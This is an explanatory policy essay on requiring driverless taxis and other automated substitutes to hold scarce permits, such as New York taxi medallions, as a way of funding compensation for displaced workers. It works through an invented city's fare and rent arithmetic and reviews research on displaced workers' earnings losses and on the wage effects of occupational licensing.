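# Licenses for automated substitutes as a way to compensate displaced workers

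## Occupational licenses, medallions and the proposal to license machines

In New York City, a taxi that picks up passengers who hail it from the curb needs a medallion, a transferable permit to operate one taxi, which the city issues in limited number. From August 2025 to March 2026, Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tested eight cars in Manhattan below 112th Street and in Downtown Brooklyn, each with a safety specialist behind the wheel. The city's transportation department reported no collisions. Waymo's permits have since expired, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration has not renewed them, according to a 2026 essay in Vital City, a journal of New York policy. A few months later, Tesla's Cybercabs appeared in the city with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*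 that the city does not count this as testing an autonomous system and so requires no permit.

When a company asks to carry paying passengers in New York without a driver, the city will have to decide what the car needs. The Vital City essay proposes requiring a taxi medallion. The city would issue no new medallions, so the company would have to buy or lease one from a current holder, and the money would go to people already in the trade.

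When a machine can do licensed work, a government can require the machine to hold a license too, limit how many it issues, and let the people already in the trade own those licenses, sell them or receive payment for them. The businesses that displace workers then fund their compensation, so it doesn't have to come from the public budget. The results depend heavily on the kind of license the government uses.

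### The driver's license and the car's medallion

An occupational license is legal permission to do a job, which a government grants on proof of qualifications, with no fixed limit on the number of holders. New York's license for taxi drivers is typical. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Road to a TLC Driver License* (2023), applicants must take a 24-hour course and score at least 70% on the exam, complete six hours of defensive driving, learn to assist passengers in wheelchairs, pass a drug test, submit a doctor's form and clear a background check. Anyone who meets these requirements can get the license, and about 180,000 drivers have one.

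The classic legal defense of such tests is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1889 decision about doctors, *Dent v. West Virginia*. Justice Field wrote that everyone may need a physician, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications" a physician has, so patients rely on a license issued by an authority that is competent to judge.

A medallion does not certify anyone's driving skill. *Taxicab Medallions* (Barlett and Yilmaz, 2011), a briefing note for the District of Columbia's chief financial officer, describes it as a metal plaque on the outside of the cab that is "not assigned to a driver." Its owner is entitled to the revenue it brings in, and can hire a driver or lease the right to use it. One person can hold both a medallion and a taxi driver's license, and New York City requires individual medallion owners to have both (NYC Business, *Medallion Owner, Individual*).

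When an owner-driver with both a driver's license and a medallion retires, nobody will buy the license, because it certifies only that this particular person passed the course and the exam. Even if the city allowed the sale, a buyer would pay little more than the price of both. But anyone who wants to put a yellow cab on the street needs a medallion, and if the city is issuing none, they have to get it from an existing owner. The price can therefore climb far above the cost of the paperwork. According to Barlett and Yilmaz, New York's medallions cost $10 in 1937 and sold for $766,000 in 2009. Prices later passed $1 million before ride-hailing apps pulled them below $200,000.

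A hard exam keeps some people out of an occupation and may well raise the pay of those who pass, but they receive that gain only while they work.

Limiting the number of licenses is not quite enough to make them an asset. For decades after 1978, San Francisco restricted the number of taxi medallions but treated them as city property. Only drivers could hold them, one each, after a wait that could last 15 years or longer, and the city prohibited their sale. Holders could earn income by leasing out their medallions but had to return them if they drove less than 800 hours a year. Barlett and Yilmaz point out that this gave aging drivers a reason to stay on the road. In New York, owners could sell their medallions and leave the trade. Schaller and Gilbert, who defend the New York system in *Villain or Bogeyman?*, call that right of transfer vital to the value medallions later acquired.

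### Two senses of grandfathering

People got New York's medallions for $10 because they were already running taxis. This is usually called grandfathering. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of its use in environmental policy, defines it as preferential treatment of existing users over new entrants on the basis of prior use. In licensing, that preference can be an exemption from a new requirement or an award of the new licenses, and the two leave people in very different positions.

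West Virginia's medical law of 1882 exempted established doctors. It required a doctor to hold a diploma from a reputable medical college or pass an examination, unless he had practiced in the state continuously for the ten years before March 1881. Dent, the physician in the Supreme Court case, had practiced only since 1876, too late to qualify for the exemption. The board of health rejected his diploma because it did not consider his college reputable, and he was fined $50 for treating patients without a certificate. The exempted doctors could keep practicing, but they gained nothing they could sell, since the state did not limit the number of doctors. Environmental rules often work the same way. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) describes standards that exempt older units or are less strict for them than for new ones.

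New York's Haas Act of 1937 stopped the issue of new taxi licenses, renewed existing ones automatically and let owners transfer them if the city approved the new owner's qualifications. There were about 13,500 cabs at the time. The number fell to 11,787 as owners left the business and the city did not reissue their licenses, and it stayed there for half a century. Demand grew after the Second World War, but the city added no cabs, and the licenses began to trade at a price. The city had grandfathered the 1937 owners in the sense of awarding them a scarce permit. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* notes that governments setting up markets in carbon, water or fishing rights also typically hand out the first rights by historical use.

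Only an award can help workers whom a machine threatens to replace. An exemption from the rules on driverless cars doesn't help a taxi driver, because those rules never applied to taxi drivers. To gain from the new permit, the driver has to own it or share in what it sells for. Any such award needs a cutoff, which will exclude some experienced workers, as one did in Dent's case after six years in the trade.

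### The proposal in four steps

Stripped of local detail, the scheme runs as follows.

1. The government requires a machine permit, meaning a license that an automated substitute must hold before it may work.
2. It limits the number of machine permits.
3. It gives or sells the permits in a way that lets incumbents gain from them.
4. It ends the requirement on a date that it sets at the start.

Many people would license machines without limiting their number or compensating displaced workers. In an interview with Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher named Bergman describes a license for AI systems that provide primary care. A system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on the national medical licensing exams, then work under supervision, then renew its license every year or two. As with an occupational license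 for people, every system that passed could practice, and doctors would receive no money from it. KQED reported that San Mateo County, California, has moved toward making companies pay for permits before humanoid robots enter the workplace, but a fee alone would not limit the number of robots. A driverless taxi might sensibly need both a safety license and one of a limited number of permits. The city could then let the limit lapse on its end date and keep the safety test permanently.

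Permits have a price only if the city limits their number, since no company will pay an incumbent for a permit the city gives to anyone who applies. A city can set this limit by requiring operators to use existing medallions, as in the Vital City plan, or by creating a separate, smaller class of permits for machines.

How incumbents gain depends on which ones the government wants to compensate. Requiring companies to acquire medallions pays whoever owns medallions. A plan floated by TaxiPoint, a London taxi trade publication, would pay drivers. Each driver would earn a stake in a medallion for every year of holding a license. After ten years, the driver would own the medallion outright and could lease or sell it to a driverless operator. A city could also auction permits and share the proceeds with workers.

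An end date is the feature that existing plans most often lack. *An act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), a New York State Senate bill, would license a limited number of driverless taxis, only to medallion owners and with no expiry date. The Vital City plan also has no expiry date. A permanent permit passes from the displaced driver to a buyer, then to another, and riders keep paying for it long after the driver has retired. A permit that expires in ten years is worth at most the income it brings in over those years, so it works more like a schedule of payments.

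### Bans, human monitors and taxes

A ban raises no money from the machines because it keeps them out. Illinois has come close to one for psychotherapy, which its law reserves to licensed therapists, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*. New York's streets are also closed to fully driverless taxis for now, so no driver there receives anything from Waymo. A permit scheme raises money only if the machines arrive. An owner who leases a medallion to a robotaxi company does better as the company expands, which turns a likely opponent into something of a partner. In practice, a permit requirement can have the same effect as a ban if the limit on permits is tiny or medallion holders refuse to sell.

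Another approach is to allow the machine but require a human worker alongside it. Minneapolis considered an ordinance that would have put human "safety monitors", paid at least the minimum wage, in self-driving cars (Rogelberg 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and in October 2026 the city council failed to override the veto (FOX 9 2026, *Driverless rideshares*). Governors in California and Colorado have vetoed bills requiring human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles. Such a rule pays workers only for the hours they spend in the vehicle, so a driver who moves to another job or retires gets nothing. The operator also has to keep paying for the labor that the technology was supposed to save, which leaves less money to compensate anyone.

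The policy most similar to licensing machines is a tax on automation. Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, proposes taxing companies that deploy AI and robots capable of autonomous decisions, partly to support displaced workers and partly to discourage automation where its benefit is marginal. With a tax, the government sets the price and the market determines the number of machines, while a permit limit does the reverse. Tax revenue also goes to the government first, whereas a driver who owns a permit can be paid directly.

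A levy is a narrower charge on new suppliers, per trip or per unit, with the proceeds set aside for a stated purpose. The District of Columbia's bill on driverless taxis, as Councilmember Charles Allen introduced it in May 2026, included a levy of 15 cents a mile, with half the proceeds going to the education and retraining of taxi and rideshare drivers, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. The bill also limited fleets to 200 vehicles until January 2028, but it did not give drivers any permits.

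### What would count as success

The scheme succeeds if displaced workers, not just license owners, recover a stated part of their loss, and if it costs less than other ways of compensating them.

Most of New York's drivers don't own a medallion. The city had about 13,200 medallions in 2011, by Barlett and Yilmaz's count. Even if each belonged to a different working driver, the owners would be only about 7% of the 180,000 people who now hold the city's driver licenses. More than 80,000 drivers work for the apps in any given month without a medallion, and thousands of medallions now belong to fleets and to lenders who foreclosed on drivers. A rule could therefore pay large sums to medallion owners and do nothing for most of the people who lose their work. The Vital City essay acknowledges this problem. It would put owner-drivers at the front of the line, and it suggests a surcharge on robotaxi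 rides to help the rest.

Ride-hailing is an imperfect guide to how self-driving cars would affect taxi drivers. Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, found that the incumbents who bore the costs of ride-hailing were mainly the owners of formerly valuable taxi licenses. Uber still needed drivers, so a cabbie without a medallion could work for it. Self-driving cars take away both the cabbie's fares and the option of driving for Uber.

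A city has to decide in advance how much of drivers' losses it will cover, or any payment can be called compensation. In late 2025, Waymo reportedly offered a $20 million fund for displaced workers in return for legal access to New York. Split among 180,000 drivers, that is a single payment of $111 each. Paying each driver $10,000 would cost $1.8 billion. The city can't judge whether either amount is adequate without also estimating what a driver stands to lose.

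The costs of a permit scheme are the rides people do not take because the permit limit made them scarce or expensive, the delay before a better service arrives, and the expense of running the system. Money that moves from a robotaxi company to a driver is a transfer, so it does not count as a cost. A levy or a direct payment out of general taxation has costs of its own, and the permit scheme has to cost less than these alternatives. Wyman doubts that protection can. She sees no general economic case for compensating taxi license owners, though possibly a fairness case for some of them, and she argues that a government that decides to compensate them should pay them money rather than continue to limit competition. A medallion requirement for robotaxis raises money by limiting competition, so its supporters have to explain why drivers should not simply get a check.

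## How a limit on machines produces money for compensation

A city can raise money to compensate displaced drivers by requiring robotaxis to hold scarce permits. The money comes from the difference between what a ride costs a robotaxi company and what riders already pay.

In an invented city, a taxi trip costs $20 to supply with a human driver, including the driver's pay, and $12 in a driverless car. Taxis compete, so the fare is $20 before driverless cars arrive. At a fare of P dollars, riders take 10 − 0.25P million trips a year, or 5 million at $20. Each driver completes 5,000 trips a year, so the city has 1,000 drivers.

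If the city allowed any number of machines, competition would push the fare down to $12, riders would take 7 million trips, and all 1,000 drivers would lose their work and receive nothing. Suppose the city instead issues machine permits that cover 2 million trips. Human drivers still carry the other 3 million, and they won't work for less than $20 a trip. A robotaxi company has no reason to charge less, because it can fill its cars at that fare. Each trip costs the company $12, so it collects $8 in rent, meaning income above what it needs to keep the service running. It can earn that rent only with a permit, so it will pay up to $8 for a permit covering one trip. If several companies want the permits, they will bid the price close to $8, and the money will go to whoever owns the permits.

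Rent = (fare − machine cost) × permitted machine trips

Permits for 2 million trips produce $16 million a year and displace 400 drivers, or $40,000 for each. Permits for 5 million trips produce $40 million and displace all 1,000 drivers, again $40,000 for each. The amount per driver stays the same as long as human drivers serve the last customer, or stand ready to at $20. It equals the 5,000 trips a driver used to make times the $8 gap in cost. This rent shows up in the price of a permit, while similar rent in licensed human trades shows up as higher wages, which economists have measured.

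The gap, and so the money the scheme raises, depends on how much cheaper the machine is than a worker. Say a driver keeps $10 of each $20 fare, or $50,000 a year, and the rest pays for the car, fuel and insurance. If the machine saves that $10 and adds $2 in other costs, a trip costs $12, and the rent is $8 a trip, or $40,000 a year for each driver. If it adds $9 instead, a trip costs $19. Companies would still have reason to replace every driver, but the rent would be only $5,000 a year for each one.

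### More compensation or cheaper rides

With permits for exactly 5 million trips, riders gain nothing from the new technology. They still pay $20 and take the same number of trips. The limit also causes a deadweight loss, because riders would have taken another 2 million trips at $12. They value those trips at between $12 and $20, on average $4 more than the trips would cost, so the loss is $8 million a year.

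If the city raises the limit to 6 million trips, the companies have to cut the fare to $16 to fill their cars. Each permitted trip now earns $4 of rent, for a total of $24 million. Riders save $4 on each of the 5 million trips they were already taking, or $20 million in total. They also take a million new trips, which are worth $2 million more to them than the fares they pay. The deadweight loss drops to $2 million.

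| Machine trips allowed | Fare | Rent per year | Rent per displaced driver | Riders' gain | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $20 | $40 million | $40,000 | $0 | $8 million |
| 6 million | $16 | $24 million | $24,000 | $22 million | $2 million |
| 6.5 million | $14 | $13 million | $13,000 | $34.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 7 million or more | $12 | $0 | $0 | $48 million | $0 |

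In every row, the rent and the last two columns add up to $48 million, the machines' value to the city before subtracting the drivers' losses. The limit determines how this total is divided.

Permit owners earn the most when the city limits trips to 5 million. Raising the limit to 6 million would benefit riders by $22 million a year but cost permit owners $16 million, so the city should expect the owners to oppose any increase.

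As the city raises the limit, the deadweight loss shrinks faster than the rent. At a limit of 5 million trips, each dollar of compensation costs the city 20 cents in rides that people don't take. At 6 million it costs about 8 cents, and at 6.5 million about 4 cents. Wyman's alternative is to pay owners money. If that money comes from general taxation, paying them is better only if raising the tax wastes less per dollar than the limit does. Permits would compare less well in a city where riders respond more strongly to fares, because more trips would disappear for each dollar the limit adds to the price.

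### A limit or a charge

The city could raise the same money without setting a limit, by charging companies a fixed amount per machine trip. With a $4 charge, each trip costs a company $16. Competition sets the fare at $16, riders take 6 million trips, and the city collects $24 million, exactly as in the second row of the table. A charge of just under $8 reproduces the first row.

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that if a regulator knows everyone's costs and benefits, it makes no difference whether it sets a price and lets producers choose how much to make, or orders the right quantity directly. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, apply the same reasoning to a proposal for governments to auction tradable permits to build robots and computing hardware and share the revenue among citizens. They treat this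 as equivalent to a tax on that equipment combined with a universal payment. They see one practical advantage in permits, because a company has to buy them before it builds anything and so has less opportunity to evade payment.

Permits and charges come apart when the city doesn't know what the machines cost. Weitzman worked out which does better on average:

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here Δ is the expected advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity. σ² measures how wrong the regulator's estimate of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is likely to be. C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with output. B″ is how steeply marginal benefit (the benefit of one more unit) changes with output, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If σ² is zero, so is Δ. Otherwise a price does better when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls,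 and a quantity does better when marginal cost rises more slowly than marginal benefit falls.

Weitzman warned that when marginal cost is nearly flat, a tiny error in the price leads to far too much or far too little output. The invented city has this problem while human drivers are still working. Every machine trip saves the same $8, so a charge of $7.90 brings in machines for all 5 million trips and a charge of $8.10 brings in none. A limit will let machines replace 200 drivers this year and 200 the next, which no charge will do reliably.

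Whether the city needs that control depends on how the harm builds up. If local employers can absorb 200 former drivers a year but not 1,000, the harm rises sharply past 200, and a limit is safer than a charge. If every driver loses the same amount no matter how many leave at once, the city gains little from controlling the pace, and a charge equal to that loss will keep out machines that save less than the drivers lose.

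Once machines carry every trip, a limit keeps fares steadier than a charge does, but the compensation money varies more with the cost of a machine trip. Suppose the city has planned for machine trips that cost $12, and they turn out to cost $14. With a limit of 6 million trips, the fare stays at $16 and the rent halves to $12 million. With a $4 charge, the fare rises to $18 and the city still collects $22 million. If the cost turns out to be $10, the limit yields $36 million and the charge $26 million.

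This matters for a technology that is likely to get cheaper. If the machine's cost falls to $8 a trip, permit owners earn $48 million a year from the 6 million permitted trips, and riders still pay $16. With the $4 charge instead, the fare falls to $12 and the fund collects $28 million. The permit owners did nothing to earn the extra money, and the drivers' losses haven't grown.

A charge also guarantees some money for each driver who loses work. If machine trips cost $17, a $4 charge brings the total to $21, so companies don't enter the market and drivers keep their jobs. With a limit of 6 million machine trips and no charge, companies would cut the fare to $17 and riders would take only 5.75 million trips. Because that is below the limit, all 1,000 drivers would lose their jobs and there would be no rent to compensate them.

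Weitzman assumed that the regulator cannot change its choice for a while. A city that revises its charge every year can correct its mistakes, and if it sells permits, it can estimate the cost gap from the price that companies bid. He also saw it as an advantage of prices that high-cost producers cut back and low-cost ones expand. Permits have the same effect if companies can trade them.

The rate also has to be high enough to fund meaningful compensation. If trips in the invented city average three miles, the District of Columbia's proposed levy of 15 cents a mile would come to 45 cents a trip and raise about $3.1 million a year, or $3,100 for each displaced driver.

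### When the rent disappears

A limit raises nothing if the city sets it too high, which in the invented city means 7 million trips or more. A city can easily do this when permits cover cars, as medallions do. A robotaxi doesn't need to sleep, so suppose it makes 10,000 trips a year, twice as many as a human driver. Giving each of the 1,000 drivers one car permit, which sounds fair, would allow 10 million trips, far more than riders want even at $12. Companies would need only 700 of the permits and would pay almost nothing for them. To keep the fare at $20, the city would have to issue 500 permits, each earning $80,000 a year, and give each driver half of one.

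A substitute that needs no permit also reduces the rent. If an app that the rules don't cover, or a fleet under another license, can carry riders for $14, no permitted taxi can charge more than that. A limit of 5 million trips would then raise at most $10 million instead of $40 million. This happened to New York's medallion owners when ride-hailing cars, which needed no medallion, took their customers.

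Drivers can reduce the money that permits raise by accepting lower fares. The example assumes they won't work for less than $20 a trip, but a driver whose next-best job pays less may prefer to cut the fare to $17.50 and keep driving. Permits for 5 million trips would then raise $27.5 million, and the drivers who stayed would have taken a pay cut that the permits were supposed to prevent.

Even with no limit, a robotaxi company without competitors would earn the rent and keep it. It would charge just under $20, replace every driver and make $40 million a year. It wouldn't cut fares if the city raised the limit to 6 million, so the gains to riders in the table depend on competition between robotaxi companies. Unless drivers bargain together, the company could also buy their permits for much less than $8 a trip, because a driver who refuses to sell earns nothing from the permit.

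A charge works better against a monopolist. The company already sets fares as high as competition from human drivers allows, so a charge of up to $8 comes out of its profit and riders pay no more. A tax on profits could collect the same money. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find that in their model such a tax doesn't change how much firms automate, but a charge on each automated task does.

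### What displaced workers lose

Compensation should be measured against what drivers lose, which is usually less than their full pay, since most will find other work. The best-known estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which used state payroll tax records to follow workers in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. The displaced workers had spent at least six years at one firm and left during a mass layoff, when the firm had shrunk by more than 30% from its peak. The paper compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs, so the estimate includes the raises they missed as well as the pay they lost.

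Six years after leaving their jobs, displaced workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than they would have otherwise, about 25% of their earlier earnings. Their pay had started to slip three years before they left, and it recovered little after the third year. Five years after leaving, workers from transportation, communication and utilities were losing $9,060 a year, in 1987 dollars, and those from finance and services $2,530. Workers in the Pittsburgh area, where unemployment was high, lost $700 more per quarter than those around Philadelphia. This gives a city with few other jobs some reason to care about the pace of automation.

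A driver in the invented city earns $50,000, so a loss of 25% is $12,500 a year. A limit of 6.5 million trips would raise $13,000 per driver, enough to cover that loss, and would still lower the fare from $20 to $14. If these numbers are roughly right, a city can fully compensate drivers and still let fares fall. But full compensation requires the machine to cost at least $2.50 less per trip than a human driver. With a smaller gap, even a limit that keeps the fare at $20 raises less than $12,500 per driver.

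Taxi drivers might lose less than these workers did, because an owner-driver has no employer to lose. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that much of the workers' loss came from something tied to the old employer, since even those who found new jobs in the same industry earned about a fifth less than expected. More recent evidence weakens that argument. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that the hourly wages of people who lost jobs in the Great Recession dropped and were slow to recover, but that losing a well-paying employer explained little of the drop.

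Drivers could also lose more than steelworkers did. A laid-off steelworker could sometimes get a job at another mill, but a driver may see machines take over delivery and trucking too. Fan (2025) estimates in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* that workers recover only around 20% of their lost wages by changing occupation, because automation and AI tend to hit jobs that use similar skills. In Fan's model of adjustment over time, workers offset about half of their losses when automation spreads gradually, but only around a third when AI spreads fast. A limit that slows the spread of machines could therefore reduce workers' losses as well as raise money to compensate them.

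Estimates specific to technology also show losses. Fortune (2026) reported that two Goldman Sachs economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, drew on four decades of data on individual workers. They tracked people who lost jobs in occupations that new technology had eroded since 1980. These workers took about a month longer to find a new job, and their real earnings fell by more than 3%, while other displaced workers saw almost no drop, according to KTVZ, a local news station. After ten years, the workers displaced by technology had fallen about 10 percentage points behind. Artisan shoemakers in the 19th century are an older case but closer to a taxi driver's position, because machines took over their skilled trade entirely. Brookings describes evidence that they suffered permanent losses in lifetime earnings when factories mechanized their craft.

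*Too fast to adjust* (2026) reports a smaller loss, averaging about 11% of weekly pay, from US survey data on displaced workers who found new jobs. Young workers earned about 95% of their old pay, prime-age workers 92% and older workers 74%. But these figures compare new pay with pay in the lost job, which may have fallen before the layoff. Jacobson and colleagues found that using earnings from only the year before the layoff would have cut their estimate nearly in half, because pay had already fallen by then. The survey figures also leave out anyone without a job. Of the 3.3 million Americans who lost long-held jobs from 2023 to 2025, 66.1% had work in January 2026, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labor force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026).

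If those without work earn nothing and the rest earn 89% of their old pay, the group has lost about 41% of its total pay. This figure is closer to an upper bound than an average, because it reflects the period soon after the layoffs and some of those people chose to retire. For the hypothetical drivers, a 41% loss would be $20,500 a year each, and a limit of 6 million trips would raise enough to cover it.

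The estimates also differ on age. In the survey data, older workers lose by far the most. In the published version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues reported that losses depended only slightly on age and sex. Their sample excluded people born before 1930, so it had nobody older than about 56, which may explain part of the difference. The Pennsylvania average is therefore not a reliable guide for a city with many drivers near retirement.

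Losses vary widely among displaced workers. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) estimated individual losses for workers who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. Most recovered quickly, and a small number with catastrophic losses drove the average. They estimated that roughly a quarter were better off after five years than they would have been without the closure. Those who adjusted well switched industries, occupations and especially regions early. Age, education and gender explained little of the variation in losses, even between workers from the same firm.

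A permit pays its owner the same amount whatever happens to them afterward. If every driver in the invented city received $13,000 a year, a driver who quickly found a better job would keep all of it, and one who never worked again would be $37,000 short. The city couldn't fix this by giving more permits to the drivers most at risk, because it can't reliably tell in advance who they are.

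## What research has measured about the value of a license

Most of the evidence on what people gain when a government restricts entry to their work comes from occupational licenses. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share ranged from 6.4% in computer and mathematical jobs to 71.3% among healthcare practitioners, and was 15.6% in transportation and material moving, which includes taxi drivers. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* that licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950.

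Median pay is $25.00 an hour for workers with a license and $18.80 for those without, according to Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers*. But licensed workers are older and better educated, so much of the gap would exist without licensing. Economists have tried to estimate how much the license itself adds.

### How much more licensed workers earn

Labor economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger used a Gallup survey that asked a national sample of Americans whether their job required a government license. About 29% said it did. They earned about 15% more than otherwise similar workers, roughly the advantage that union members have, according to *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* (2009), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

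In a second survey, Kleiner and Krueger (2009) put the overall earnings advantage of a license slightly higher, at about 18%. Their paper, *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that workers earned the most where several levels of government licensed the same job. Government certification, which vouches for a worker's skill but doesn't stop anyone else from doing the job, added much less.

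*Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* (Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, 2018) used the 2008 panel of a Census Bureau income survey. Workers with a license or certification earned 5.7% more on average than workers with neither, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021). They were also more likely to have a job and to get health insurance from their employer. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists left open whether these workers gained because their occupations had restricted supply or because they had reputations that customers valued.

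The sociologist Beth Redbird found that licensing did not raise pay. In *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, Redbird (2017) describes matching licensing laws from the statutes and administrative codes of all 50 states to 30 years of data on more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations. The study compared workers in the same occupation and year, such as hairdressers, between states that licensed them and states that didn't. Licensing lowered the typical weekly wage by between 0.19% and 1.23%, and pay had not risen even 20 years after a law passed. The number of workers in the licensed occupation grew by more than 7%. Redbird's explanation is that a license gives people without connections a published route into a job, and that vocational schools then open to prepare them for it.

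Kleiner and two other economists criticized Redbird's study in the Mercatus Center's *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*. They pointed out that its 4.5 million workers, divided among 30 years, 50 states and hundreds of occupations, average fewer than ten per group. The wage data also omit the self-employed, who make up about 14% of licensed workers. And Redbird counted everyone in an occupation as licensed if a law covered it, although most engineers, for example, can legally work without a license.

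Small groups make an estimate less precise, but they don't by themselves push it toward zero. The objection about engineers is stronger, because counting unlicensed workers as licensed understates whatever a license is worth to its holder. A legislator may still care more about Redbird's question of how a licensing law affects a whole occupation, including workers who never get a license.

Redbird's finding that licensing adds workers is harder to reconcile with other research. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared workers on either side of state borders where licensing rules differ and found that licensing reduced the supply of labor to an occupation by 17% to 27%.

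### Who pays for the higher wages

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated what licensing costs workers and consumers. States differ in which jobs they license, and the study uses those differences. For example, dispensing opticians, who supply prescription glasses, need a license in 21 states, including Texas but not Louisiana. Suppose opticians earn 20% more in Texas than in Louisiana, while workers in other occupations earn 5% more. The method attributes 5% to general differences between the states and the remaining 15% to licensing.

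Kleiner and Soltas compared licensing across states for hundreds of occupations, using 2015 to 2018 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They measured each state's policy on an occupation by the share of workers in it who said they had a license. They left out occupations that every state licenses, such as doctors and lawyers, because there were no states without licensing to compare with.

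Licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raised hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut the number of workers by 29%. Workers in licensed occupations had about 0.4 more years of schooling and started about 1.1 years later. The number of workers aged 25 or younger fell by 48%.

Workers give up earnings while they train for a license, so higher pay alone doesn't show that they gained from it. Kleiner and Soltas reasoned that more people would enter an occupation if the higher wage more than repaid the training, but far fewer did. They estimate that getting licensed costs a worker about 11% of lifetime income and that higher wages repay only about 60% of that.

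Consumers pay higher prices for services from licensed workers, but they also value those services more, which offsets about 80% of the price increase.

To add up the two effects, Kleiner and Soltas used the occupation's surplus, which is everything workers and consumers together gain from being able to trade its services rather than having the occupation banned. Licensing reduces this surplus by about 12%. If opticians' services generated a surplus of $100 million a year, licensing would reduce it by about $12 million, with workers losing $8 million and consumers a little under $4 million. The paper therefore reports that workers bear about 70% of the loss and consumers about 30%. The estimate of consumers' loss is too imprecise to rule out zero, and the workers' share ranges from 50% to 80% depending on assumptions about how strongly people prefer particular occupations and how easily customers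 switch between them.

Most of the 15% wage premium is therefore compensation for training, not rent. On these estimates, a 15% raise doesn't fully make up for more than a year of training. Rent goes to workers who get the raise without the training. Kleiner and Soltas note that if a law grandfathers existing workers, the burden falls on later entrants, which fits the fact that incumbents often support licensing.

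The results apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Consumers seem to value a license more in occupations that most states license, and Kleiner and Soltas conclude that licensing probably does more good than harm where every state requires it.

The employment estimate is also less certain than the wage estimate. In a comparison of only related occupations within the same state, the wage effect barely changed, at 14%, but the fall in employment shrank to 8% and was no longer statistically significant.

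### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from who chooses to get a license. In Kleiner and Soltas's data, licensed workers earned about 30% more than unlicensed ones. Comparing people of similar age, sex, race and family situation in the same occupation and state reduced that to 16%, and comparing states by the share of workers with licenses gave 15%. Because licensed workers could still differ in ways the survey doesn't record, such as talent, Kleiner and Soltas also split workers by how often people like them change occupations. Licensing drove away about half of the most mobile group and almost none of the least mobile, yet it raised wages by 15% in both. If licensing raised average pay mainly by screening out weaker workers, wages should have risen much more in the group that lost half its members.

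Some of the spread in the estimates also comes from mixing certification with licensing. Gittleman and colleagues' 5.7% covers both. Kleiner and Krueger found that certification adds much less than licensing, so the combined figure understates the value of a license alone.

Survey errors can bias estimates in the opposite direction. In the Current Population Survey, only 68% of workers in occupations that every state licenses reported having a license. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that correcting for such errors would lower their estimates by at most 30%, leaving a wage effect of at least about 11%.

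Spillovers complicate any comparison of licensed and unlicensed workers. Brookings explains that people whom a license keeps out crowd into other occupations and lower the pay there. Using those occupations as a benchmark makes their lower pay look like a gain to licensed workers. Kleiner and Soltas argue that this bias is trivial in their data because any one occupation in one state is a tiny part of the national labor market. That argument is convincing for opticians in Texas, but less so for a whole labor market in which a fifth of all jobs need a license.

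The studies suggest that a license raises pay by between 5% and 15%, with most of the evidence that isolates the effect of licensing in the upper half of that range. Redbird's finding of no effect on pay shows that a new law may do little for an occupation if many of its members can work without a license.

### What grandfathered workers gained, and when

Han and Kleiner's *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering* (2018) is the study closest to the question of compensating incumbents. It covers 13 occupations that every state now licenses, including barbers, nurses, accountants and physicians, from 1940 to 2015. States began licensing these occupations at different times, so Han and Kleiner could compare workers under a licensing law with workers in the same occupation in states that had not yet passed one.

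Wages were about 5% higher four to ten years after a state began licensing an occupation and almost 20% higher after more than a century. Han and Kleiner give two reasons for this slow growth. Workers with less training take decades to retire, and a licensed occupation can keep raising its entry requirements. The requirement for accountants rose from four years of university to five in the 1990s, and the requirement for physical therapists rose from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. Existing members did not have to meet the new standards.

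The study identified grandfathered workers by comparing each person's likely years in the occupation with the years since the law took effect. An occupational therapist with ten years of experience, in a state that had licensed therapists for five, counted as grandfathered. These workers earned 4% to 6% more than unlicensed workers in the comparison group, and the advantage grew by about 0.2% a year. The published version, *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Wage Determination* (Han and Kleiner, 2021), covers 15 occupations and reports a gain of almost 5%.

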